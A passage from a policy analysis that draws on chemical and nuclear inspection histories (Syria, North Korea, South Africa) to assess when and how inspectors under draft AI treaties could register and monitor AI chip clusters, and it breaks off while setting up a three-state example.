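| First inspections | 1 October 2013 | Inspectors arrived on 1 October |
| Full initial declaration | 27 October 2013 | Syria filed it on 23 October |
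| Inspection of every listed site | 27 October 2013 | Inspectors had reached 21 of 23 sites |
| Destruction of equipment for making chemical weapons and filling munitions | 1 November 2013 | Syria had made it unusable by 31 October |
| Elimination of all chemical weapons | First half of 2014 | The last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, and destruction abroad ended in January 2016 |

Inspectors reached Damascus 17 days after Syria deposited its instrument of accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention and 13 days before the convention formally bound it. They could start so soon because Syria had given the OPCW a first list of its weapons and sites on 19 September. The civil war made two sites too dangerous to visit in the first month. Syrian personnel filmed one of them with sealed cameras the inspectors had given them.

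Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The most dangerous were due to leave the country by the end of 2013, but the first cargo left the port of Latakia on 7 January 2014, and Syria blamed the fighting for further delays. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea that summer. Commercial plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest. Syria took longer to destroy its production facilities, and the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last two in 2018.

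This timetable was far quicker than the convention's ordinary schedule and removed most of Syria's chemical weapons during a war, but it did not produce a complete declaration. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to examine the declaration, which Syria amended many times over the next decade. The additions included a plant that had made ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. Syria also said it had used up or converted about 2,000 chemical bombs, but could not prove it. By the time the government fell, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

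The most serious evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete came in April 2017, when sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible and found that impurities in the sarin matched a precursor from Syria's stockpile. Investigators could make this comparison because the OPCW had samples of the chemicals removed in 2014. The early inspections had not found everything, but they gave investigators a baseline for detecting the omission later.

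President Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general met the new leadership in Damascus in February 2025, and the organisation's experts began visiting sites again in March. The new authorities took the experts to places that Assad's government had never declared, and the experts interviewed people who had worked on the programme. The OPCW said more than 100 other sites might have been involved, several times the number Syria had originally listed. Israel bombed some suspected weapons sites after Assad fell, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons.

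The new government wanted to account fully for Syria's chemical weapons programme, but it had not run the programme and did not know everything about it. At the end of 2025 the OPCW still could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. The Executive Council's July 2026 decision on restoring Syria's rights in the organisation recognised a change in the government's conduct, which is easier to judge than whether every old store has been found.

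### What explains the difference

| | North Korea | South Africa | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from joining to first inspection | 6 years and 5 months | About 4 months | 17 days |
| Access | Declared sites, with restrictions; no access to the two suspected waste stores after September 1992 | Every place the team asked to visit | Declared sites, limited by war; wider after December 2024 |
| Outside intelligence | American satellite photographs of the waste stores | Information about the Kalahari site | American and Russian estimates of the stockpile |
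| Willingness to disclose | Low | High for uranium; weapons history withheld until 1993 | Low until the change of government |
| Completeness of the declaration | Never confirmed | Confirmed for highly enriched uranium after 26 months | Unconfirmed after 12 years |

How much each state disclosed seems to have depended more on its willingness than on how long it had before inspectors arrived. South Africa had decided to give up its weapons before it joined, and wanted other governments to believe it. Syria joined to avoid an attack and seems to have declared what it thought it could not hide. The United States and Russia had privately agreed on an estimate of about 1,000 tonnes for Syria's stockpile, so they would have challenged a much smaller declaration at once. They had no similar count of its laboratories and bombs.

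Outside intelligence helped inspectors decide where to look, but they still needed permission to go there. In North Korea, the photographs gave the IAEA a strong case for a special inspection, but the agency could not carry one out. South Africa's consent helped inspectors more than any photograph, though even with it they learned the purpose of the Kalahari site only after the government told them about the programme.

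What inspectors can learn after a delay also depends on the type of weapon. They can sometimes work out how much nuclear material should exist, because uranium passes through a few large plants that keep accounts and reactors leave isotopic traces in their fuel. They have fewer such checks for chemical weapons, because the ingredients have commercial uses and a state can burn or dump a batch without leaving a clear shortfall. If Syria had waited six years to admit inspectors, they would probably have found even less than they did.

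Three cases cannot show how much verification improves with each month cut from the gap between joining a treaty and being inspected. All three states had weapons programmes, so they are a poor guide to the far larger number of members with none to hide. They also differed in much more than timing, and Syria was at war. The IAEA and the OPCW cannot know what they missed, so it is risky to treat South Africa as a complete success just because nobody has found anything since.

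The details of each case are better evidence than a comparison of the three totals. In North Korea, inspectors missed the reactor's early operation, the 1989 shutdown and the first reprocessing, all of which they could have observed if they had arrived earlier. In Syria, the fast start let inspectors secure most of the stockpile before the war or the government could scatter it.

### Would a determined state hide its weapons anyway?

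Syria is good evidence for people who doubt that deadlines can stop a determined cheat. It had 17 days, with inspectors on the way and the Security Council watching, and it still kept part of its programme secret. A state also chooses when to join, so it can move weapons, clean buildings and shred documents the month before, when it has no duty to admit inspectors. South Africa did most of its dismantling in the 17 months between de Klerk's order and accession. A shorter deadline for inspections might only lead a dishonest government to start hiding things earlier.

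A programme is easier to hide when a state has more time. North Korea had years to decide which story to tell, bury a waste store, let trees grow over it and even make new plutonium. A government that must admit inspectors within weeks has to hide what it already has, often under satellite observation, and may leave traces in its hurry. If it prepares before joining, it has to stop or conceal production before the treaty binds it. This constrains a state that wants to keep producing, but it constrains a state that only wants to keep a few finished weapons much less.

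An early inspection can also make a lie harder to maintain. Once a state has filed its declaration and inspectors have taken samples, its later statements must all be consistent with both. North Korea's account of its plutonium failed within about two months of the first inspection. Syria's account of its chemical weapons held up for longer, but samples taken in 2014 helped connect its stockpile to an attack in 2017.

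A short deadline is not enough to establish that a state's declaration is complete. Inspectors needed two years of full cooperation to account for South Africa's bomb uranium, even with most of the records intact. A deadline can bring inspectors in before much of the evidence disappears, but the state still has to give them access to it, which North Korea refused to do in 1993.

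## Start dates in draft AI treaties and what could be monitored at once

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would limit AI, and inspectors would look mainly for computer chips. Training an advanced AI system takes an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The drafts cap the number of calculations. A state would declare where its chips are, and inspectors would check the declaration and then monitor how the chips are used.

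*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timetable. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, or AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, but smaller ones would not. Scher and colleagues describe many of the draft's numbers as best guesses.

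### 120 days to register the chips

The main deadline is 120 days after the agreement enters into force. By then, each state must find every covered chip cluster on its territory, register it and bring it into a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a covered cluster. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. The state must then send an updated register at least every 90 days.

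A large data centre can become a declared facility without its chips being moved, and can stay in private hands, once inspectors can monitor it. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as customers of cloud computing companies already do.

If the agreement took effect on 1 January 2027, the dates would be as follows.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
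|---|---|---|
| Limits on training apply | None, so from entry into force | 1 January 2027 |
| State gives notice of its last chip movements | 14 days before the move | 17 April 2027 |
| State has found, registered and consolidated its clusters | 120 days | 1 May 2027 |
| State updates its register | 90 days | 30 July 2027 |
| First routine inspection | None | None |

The draft allows inspectors to observe the consolidation, so they could arrive in January. It also requires continuous on-site monitoring of declared facilities, but if a state waits until the last permitted day to list a facility, inspectors may not reach it before 1 May. The 120-day limit is four times what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a declaration, though much shorter than the NPT's eighteen months.

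Some duties protect evidence in the meantime. From the first day, a state may not destroy chips, even broken ones, without oversight, or split up a cluster to bring it under the limit. The technical body must approve every move of chips. Inspectors could compare the register with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, which would give them a list the state did not write. None of these duties binds a state before it joins.

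The draft also bars training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved them in writing. The inspectors must check that each run uses only techniques on an approved list, which the technical body has to draw up first. This gives a state that wants to train such systems a reason to admit inspectors quickly, as buyers of reactors have under the NPT, unless it plans to train in secret.

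Similarly, a factory must stop making new chips until monitoring is in place. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC probably makes the main processors for most AI chips in two or three plants. Taiwan's disputed status complicates monitoring there, so they suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections, a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The coalition would have to negotiate a similar agreement separately, and the draft sets no deadline for that.

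Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site at any time after the treaty enters into force. Once the coalition's Executive Council approves the request, the inspected state has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

The 24 hours run from the Council's decision, and the Council has no deadline for deciding. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection but does not have to approve it. The draft also requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors, and it sets no deadline for drawing up a list of acceptable names.

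### A coalition or a new agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same limits of 120 days, 90 days and 24 hours. It gives the work to a new International Superintelligence Agency. A majority of the agency's 15-member council could approve a challenge inspection, so no single government could block one.

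But the agency would not exist until the treaty took effect, and within 120 days it would have to process registers from every member. The American inspectorate for the INF Treaty took longer than that to prepare, even though it already had a list of Soviet sites. The new agency could be ready in time only if governments hired and trained its staff before the treaty took effect, as the test-ban treaty's readiness rule encourages. The coalition could probably start faster because it relies on its members' own inspectors and intelligence services.

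The two drafts also differ on what happens if inspectors are not ready. In the coalition version, training may not start until they are. In the agency version, a state that reports a planned training run may start it after 30 days if the agency has neither replied nor asked for more time, so an agency that is still short of staff could approve training by default.

### A state that joins later

Neither draft says how a state joins after the agreement has taken effect or sets a separate deadline for a state that does. Suppose the agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and a state joins on 1 January 2030. If the 120 days run from the date the agreement first took effect, the deadline passed on 1 May 2027 and the state must provide a complete register on the day it joins. If they run from the date the agreement takes effect for that state, the register is due on 1 May 2030. Nuclear treaties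 offer precedents for both readings, so the drafters could settle the point in a few words.

The omission matters more for chips the state already has than for chips it buys after joining, which the coalition would have tracked since they left the factory. Members normally may not sell AI chips to non-members, so a state that had stayed out for years might own few recent ones, but it could have bought some from smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Sales records would not show where those chips ended up.

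### Drafts without deadlines

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that specifies when late joiners become bound but sets no date for monitoring. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state deposited its ratification. Any state that joined later would be bound 30 days after depositing its own, and would from then on have to prohibit AI systems above a limit that starts at 10²⁴ operations.

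Miotti's draft treaty would require members to report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities", which it does not name. Members would also have to negotiate in good faith over an enforcement agency and over access for independent investigators. The draft sets no deadline for either duty. A state that deposited its instrument on 1 January 2027 would be bound on 31 January, but could then negotiate for years without missing a deadline. The NPT, by contrast, sets a date by which the inspection agreement must be in force. Miotti offers his text as a template, and a government could add deadlines to these two articles without changing the rest.

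Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building an International AI Agency in five phases. It would begin with safety tests of the most advanced systems. Governments would then expand their network of AI safety institutes and develop safeguards at international summits. The agency would start monitoring compliance in the fourth phase and try out data-centre audits and inspections only in the fifth. Belfield says building such institutions may take years or decades.

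The IAEA was more than thirteen years old before it had a model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, but that delay is a poor guide to how quickly an inspectorate can write its rules. Most of the delay came before the NPT, when the agency had little need for a model, and its Board approved one about a year after that treaty took effect.

Belfield's plan would also limit the harm from a late start by barring a state from importing advanced chips until the agency had certified its domestic regulation. Checks on a new importer would therefore begin before it had many chips. This rule would do much less to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or China, which has a growing chip industry of its own.

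### What inspectors could find on the first day

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and the substations and transmission lines that supply such sites are visible in satellite images. Sixteen H100s, by contrast, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger. Scher and colleagues estimate that governments could locate the large sites in days or weeks. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

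An appendix to their draft sets out a schedule for registering clusters by size. It can be compared with the time each cluster would need to perform the banned number of operations, if each chip manages about 10¹⁵ a second:

*Time to reach the ban = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second)*

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the ban | Registered by | Main ways to find the cluster from abroad |
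|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, whistleblowers, some help from satellites |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |

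For all but the largest clusters, the registration dates roughly match the times in the second column, though only at the bottom of each size range. Inspectors would reach a cluster of 1,000 chips about when a banned run started on the first day could finish. But a cluster of just under 1,000 chips has until day 100, by which time it could have performed eight times the banned number of operations.

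The draft's main text sets a single deadline of 120 days, in which large sites could do much more unmonitored computing than small ones. A data centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 10²⁷ operations in that time, a thousand times the limit. The notes to that article mention declaring the largest sites first as an alternative.

The main text requires every covered cluster to be in the register within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years to find those with between 16 and 100 chips. Owners should have reported all their clusters by day 100, so the extra time is for finding the ones they did not report. An honest government could therefore miss the legal 120-day deadline by twenty months, and other members would struggle to distinguish it from one that was hiding chips.

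The first-day target depends on work done beforehand, and a state that joined at short notice might have done none of it. On day 1, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips, supported by aerial surveillance. Scher and colleagues want governments to have tracked clusters of more than 1,000 chips, trained staff and prepared buildings for relocated chips by then. AI companies could install cameras and other equipment themselves, so that inspectors would only have to check it.

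A few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so most chips would come under monitoring in the first days, even though most clusters would still be unregistered. Scher and colleagues base this forecast on a curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers, a method that cannot show how many secret ones exist.

The search for small clusters could also become harder as it goes on. Each year, better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what they were. If that continued, two chips could do after two years what 16 could do at the start. The 16-chip limit would then be far too high by the time inspectors had found every cluster above it. The draft restricts research partly to prevent this.

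A treaty with a higher limit on training would be easier to monitor when it first takes effect. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that figure, so inspectors could safely leave small clusters until later. But states could also train much more capable systems without breaking the treaty.

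### What the chips are doing

A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new AI system or running an existing one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates checking that declared uses of chips are as described from checking that there are no undeclared uses. These tasks correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it leaves out the small clusters that are hardest to find.

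Baker and colleagues describe six monitoring methods and their readiness. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because employees may be loyal to a secret project or lie convincingly. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. States could probably get around all three until researchers solve several technical problems, such as how to tell from intercepted data whether a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

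Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others, estimate that developing on-chip monitoring that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years, although less secure versions might be ready in months. Aarne's group thought that replacing existing chips with secure ones might then take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that retrofitting the old chips would take only one or two, provided governments are already tracking them. The full wait would be three to seven years with retrofitting, or six to nine with new chips. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since Aarne's report.

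Until then, they would rely on inspectors with continuous access to the chips. Scher and Lisa Thiergart had argued in a 2024 report that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. A permanent presence has a precedent in private industry, since the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

The inspectors could begin by counting the chips and comparing serial numbers with the register, then install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also have the operator replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. Training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished system does, so a data centre with slow cables could still answer users' questions but could not train a large new system.

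Finally, the operator would declare what the chips had been computing, and inspectors would rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. This check is less ready than the others because inspectors would need a separate set of computers that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator could design code and data to pass a partial rerun. If inspectors cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off.

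Inspectors are a weaker substitute for automated monitoring at military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues suggest giving foreign inspectors less physical access there and relying more on automated monitoring. But secure automated monitoring may take years to develop, so at first these sites would be among the hardest to check without shutting them down.

Slow cables also don't show how people use a finished system. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems did not obviously seem able to do research that would speed up the creation of superintelligence, so their draft concentrates on training. They warn that monitoring will become harder the longer AI improves before an agreement takes effect. A treaty that started several years later might also have to monitor the use of existing systems from its first day, and they say it is unclear how difficult that would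 be.

The draft's ban on certain AI research is even harder to verify, because researchers can work on new methods without a large data centre. Interviews could start almost immediately, since they need no new technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced work. Intelligence services would probably notice a secret project that employed many of these people, but they could easily miss a handful of researchers developing a different approach on ordinary computers.

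## Whether an AI agency should monitor new members immediately or in phases

An AI agency could apply all its monitoring duties to a new member from the first day or phase them in. Drafters of AI treaties have not settled on either approach. Scher and colleagues give every covered chip cluster the same 120 days in their main text, but elsewhere they discuss schedules that vary with cluster size. Belfield would leave inspections until last. The choice matters more for AI than it did for nuclear material, because a state with enough chips could break an AI treaty within days.

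### What 1,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a state joins a treaty that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and hides 1,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, a fast but imprecise format, and average half their top speed. Each chip then performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

*Operations = number of chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × number of days*

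A thousand chips would perform about 8.6 × 10²² operations a day and pass the limit in just under 12 days. The table gives totals for three delays: the 60 days between deposit and declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 120 days in the draft AI treaty, and the eighteen months in the NPT.

| Time without inspectors | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
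| 120 days | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 18 months | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The hidden chips could perform that many in a little under eight months, so they could do it twice in eighteen months. In sixty days, they could match the training of gpt-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI system that anyone can download, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Even the 17 days that inspectors took to reach Syria would have been too long.

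Some of the assumptions make cheating look easier than it would be. Scher and colleagues call the assumed speed optimistic, though realistic. With 16-bit numbers, which many developers have used for training, the chips would need about 23 days to pass the limit. The formula also assumes a single run over fast connections, with no breakdowns or failed attempts. A real project would also need good data and experienced engineers, which a count of operations leaves out.

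It also leaves out improvements in method, which would help a cheat. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a developer could match GPT-4 three years after its release with about 7 × 10²³ operations. The hidden chips could perform that many in nine days.

The draft also sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of AI systems that existed before the agreement. A state that already had a capable system could pass this limit in 28 hours with 1,000 chips. With 16 chips, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, doing so would take 73 days.

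### The case for immediate monitoring

The argument for immediate monitoring depends on four claims: a state can finish prohibited work during a long gap before inspections, the results outlast the gap, chips become harder to find with time, and inspectors can do something useful as soon as they arrive.

The calculation above supports the claim that a state could finish in time. Scher and colleagues similarly put the largest clusters first because these can reach the limits soonest, but applying that reasoning to a state that joins years later is an inference from their figures. One objection is that a state could legally do the same work before joining. A government could train a system the treaty forbids in December and join in January, and inspections on the first day would not undo that.

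The objection is strong for a state that already has the chips, but weaker for one that joins in order to get them. Under the draft, members may normally buy AI chips from one another, but non-members may not. If a new member could buy chips before monitoring began, it could do work that it could not have done outside the treaty.

A government can also easily keep the results of AI training, because a trained AI system is a set of files that it can copy onto ordinary storage drives and put in a safe. Inspectors could later count every chip in the country without finding those files, whereas North Korea's reprocessing left traces in plutonium and waste. Scher and colleagues argue that once a system capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones.

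An AI system trained in secret could keep its lead for years if a treaty stopped companies from training better ones. AI systems have become outdated quickly, which suggests that a secret one might soon be worth little, but that happened while companies were free to improve on them. The prediction of a lasting lead is also an inference, and it depends on the ban working well everywhere else.

Sales data gives some support to the claim that hidden chips become harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, identifies the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. Investigators could probably trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If these were all comparable to H100s, they would be enough for a thousand clusters like the one in the example. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that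 a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody can fully rule out a hidden one.

Searching early helps because the invoices are recent, the technicians remember what they installed, and many of the chips are still in buildings that outsiders know about. But investigators can also gain evidence over time, because each year of secret operation adds electricity bills, repairs and former employees who might talk. Chips left unused in a warehouse produce much less evidence, so a government willing to wait before using them has the best chance of keeping them hidden.

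Belfield suggests that such stockpiles are less worrying because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within months or years. This holds under his plan, which lets AI development continue. But the draft by Scher and colleagues bans research into more efficient chips, so an old stockpile would remain useful until the chips wore out.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections could start immediately. These inspections would secure declared chips, but they would not find hidden ones and would reveal little about what the chips were computing. Monitoring on the first day would therefore consist largely of counting chips and controlling access to them.

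### The case for phases

Inspectors will be scarce at first, and Scher and colleagues suggest that a schedule based on size might better match what governments can verify. Each inspector can cover more chips at a larger site. Keeping one inspector at a site around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. Three clusters of 50 chips each would therefore occupy 15 inspectors, or one for every ten chips. Even if a data centre with 100,000 chips needed 50 inspectors, each would cover 2,000 chips.

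But a shortage at the start of a treaty does not justify a delay for every later member. The chemical convention gave no delay to states that joined after its phase-in for ordinary plants ended. An AI agency could do the same. It could also require a state to move small clusters into fewer buildings, as the draft allows, so that a small team could cover more clusters.

Secrecy is a more lasting problem. Belfield writes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have similar fears, since a competitor could use a stolen copy of a system immediately. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They propose limiting verification to large-scale computing and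 using monitoring devices that both sides have examined.

This is a good reason to delay access to code and data, but not to delay counting chips. Inspectors at the gates of Soviet and American missile plants could weigh vehicles without seeing the production line. The draft AI treaty also has rules to protect secrets when inspectors review a planned training run. Inspectors may examine code and data at the site, with a log of what they open, but may not take away data or storage devices.

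A third argument for phases is that most countries have too few chips to be dangerous. Belfield notes that regulating the largest training runs means regulating five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and he would inspect only the largest clusters. If he is right, inspecting every university computer room would be expensive and prevent little.

The main reason to doubt this, given by Scher and Thiergart, is that developers are getting better at distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on the same AI system. A state could combine sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for a run that would normally need one huge data centre, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. In principle, 63 sets of 16 chips could match the 1,000 chips in the example, although slow connections between them would waste some of their capacity. The draft counts chips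 that work together as one covered cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the chips were connected.

Exempting small states also raises a problem the IAEA had with its small quantities protocol, where the only evidence that a state qualified was the state's own statement. An AI agency could avoid this by inspecting small members rarely but keeping the right to visit them at any time.

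Finally, heavy duties on the first day might deter a government from joining. Scher and colleagues make a related argument, that lighter checks at sensitive sites would make their agreement more acceptable. A state outside the treaty is neither bound nor inspected, so a 120-day gap in inspections does less harm than a year's delay in joining. From this we can infer that phasing is worthwhile if it brings a state in more than 120 days sooner and the state does not cheat during the gap.

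It is unclear whether first-day duties deter states from joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members despite its 30-day deadline and members' right to demand a challenge inspection from the start, although governments may find that right easier to accept because nobody has used it. Other terms in the draft AI treaty would probably worry a government more. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its covered clusters or permanently disable them. A government that could accept those terms would be unlikely to refuse to join because inspectors were due in January instead of May.

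### Phasing by size, intrusiveness or date

People who favour phased monitoring may mean different things. An agency could start with the largest sites, start with the least intrusive checks, or postpone a duty for everyone until a set date.

Scher and colleagues give an example of phasing by size in their notes on the 120-day rule. States would declare and consolidate all data centres with more than 100,000 H100s or equivalent in the first 10 days, then those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. They do not specify the later steps.

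The proposed dates are still too late to stop a large site from breaking the limit. A data centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 10 days, some 85 times the limit. One with slightly fewer chips might not be monitored until day 40, and could reach 340 times the limit by then. The schedule would be better than the single 120-day deadline, but sites this large could reach the limit in three hours, so no deadline measured in days would stop them.

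Scher and colleagues warn that a staged approach might give states more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centres. For example, a government with 12,000 chips in one building could move 3,000 elsewhere and drop below the second threshold. They see the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent for leaving the hardest cases aside, since it did not cover underground nuclear tests because other countries would have struggled to detect them.

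An agency could remove much of the opportunity to hide chips by phasing in only the inspections. Every state would immediately declare all its covered clusters and stop moving chips, and inspectors would then visit the largest sites first. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly like this. The draft AI treaty already restricts the movement of chips, but it does not require a register until day 120. An owner can count the chips in a known cluster in an afternoon, so a much shorter deadline would be reasonable, at least for large sites.

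If the agency phased monitoring by intrusiveness, it would start monitoring the same sites all at once and add stronger checks over time. Belfield proposes that it begin by checking that AI companies have published the safety policies they promised. Later it would send coded challenges to chips over a network to find out whether they were busy, without revealing what they were computing. Inspectors would come last, and might examine only a random selection of chips for tampering. Belfield points out that the IAEA started small too, with rules that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

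This protects secrets well, but Belfield's order is a poor fit for a treaty that bans large training runs. Published policies would not reveal a forbidden run, and coded challenges work only on chips the agency knows about. An agency could instead start by counting chips, filming the doors and measuring electricity use, since these physical checks expose few secrets. It could get access to code later, once both sides trusted the procedures.

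Some other checks would demand little of a new member. *How to Catch a GPU* groups methods for finding hidden data centres by what they require. Some need no help from the state, some need access to its airspace, and others need its electricity companies to cooperate. A treaty could require members to allow survey flights and hand over electricity records from the first day, before inspectors entered any building.

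Phasing by date is the easiest kind to write and usually the weakest, because a data centre with 100,000 chips gets as much time as a cluster of 20. It does suit duties that nobody can yet carry out, so if secure monitoring features inside chips take years to develop, a treaty has to set a later date for them. That date should be the same for all members. Otherwise, a state that joined in the tenth year would get a new delay for equipment that everyone else already used.

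### Rules that make the gap less useful

Because even short deadlines leave large sites time to cheat, a treaty could also limit what a state gains from the wait.

The most direct way to prevent forbidden training before inspectors arrive is to switch chips off. The draft already requires operators to do this when inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, and it requires continuing checks that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues do not say that the rule applies automatically to a new member. If it did, every covered cluster would stay off from the day the state joined until inspectors arrived, and a large declared site could not perform forbidden training during that time.

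Other members could partly check compliance from outside. Satellites would probably detect the heat from a large data centre that kept running, but not from 50 chips in an office building. The rule would not stop a state from using hidden chips, since a government that conceals a cluster will also ignore an order to turn it off.

Switching off the chips would be expensive. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would have cost roughly $3 billion. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million, not counting losses to the hospitals and businesses that rely on the services. The cost would give the state a strong reason to admit inspectors quickly, but it would also give a rival on the agency's council a reason to delay them. The Euratom states objected to the guillotine clause for much the same reason. To deal with this, a treaty could let the chips run under operator-installed cameras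 if inspectors did not arrive within, say, 10 days.

Slowing the connections between chips would cost less, because the data centre could keep serving its users. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else, which they think would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Operators could make the changes before the state joined, and inspectors could check them on arrival. Any group could still train a model by itself, and 128 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 91 days, so inspectors would have to arrive well before then.

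A treaty can also withhold benefits until monitoring is running. Belfield proposes a ban on exporting advanced chips to uncertified states, which he calls a Secure Chips Agreement. He compares it to the NPT's restrictions on nuclear exports and thinks it could work because a handful of allied countries control the supply of these chips.

Belfield also lists objections to his proposed agreement. Refusing to sell chips encourages smuggling and gives excluded states a reason to build their own chip industries. Countries that import many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent a system that allows only some states to have them. China might see the agreement as another hostile act. He replies that American export controls already cut off China's access, and his agreement would at least offer a way to regain it.

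The draft by Scher and colleagues grants this benefit earlier, because chip sales to a member are presumed approved as soon as it joins, although the coalition would track the chips. Delaying deliveries until inspectors had completed the baseline inspection would be a small change and would strengthen the incentive. In the meantime, the new member could rent computing power for its companies from data centres already monitored in other countries.

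Withholding chips most affects states that want more of them and cannot make their own. It would not stop a state from misusing the chips it already had.

The remaining option, which none of these drafts requires, is to inspect before a state joins. Scher and colleagues recommend early tracking and voluntary disclosure, but as preparation for the founding members. A rule for later joiners could require a baseline inspection before the state deposits its instrument. Inspectors would count the chips, record serial numbers and install cameras, so monitoring would already be running when the prohibitions took effect. Syria admitted inspectors before the Chemical Weapons Convention formally bound it, though under threat of attack.

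Inspecting a state before it joins poses two difficulties. The state has no duty yet to let inspectors in, so inspections would need a separate agreement on visas, immunities and access, and negotiating one could take as long as the delay it was meant to remove. The state also remains free to train any AI model it likes while it waits to join. A treaty could address both difficulties by applying its inspection rules and its limits provisionally from the day the government asks to join. A government that turned inspectors away would not become a member and would get no chips.

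### Three new members

Suppose three states join on the same day. The first has a single declared data centre, with 120,000 H100s that run AI services for the state's companies. The second has three clusters of 50 chips each, at a university, a hospital and a weather office. The third declares 2,000 chips, but foreign intelligence services suspect that it has hidden another 1,000. We assume in the table that phasing by size would reach all sites with fewer than 10,000 chips by day 120.

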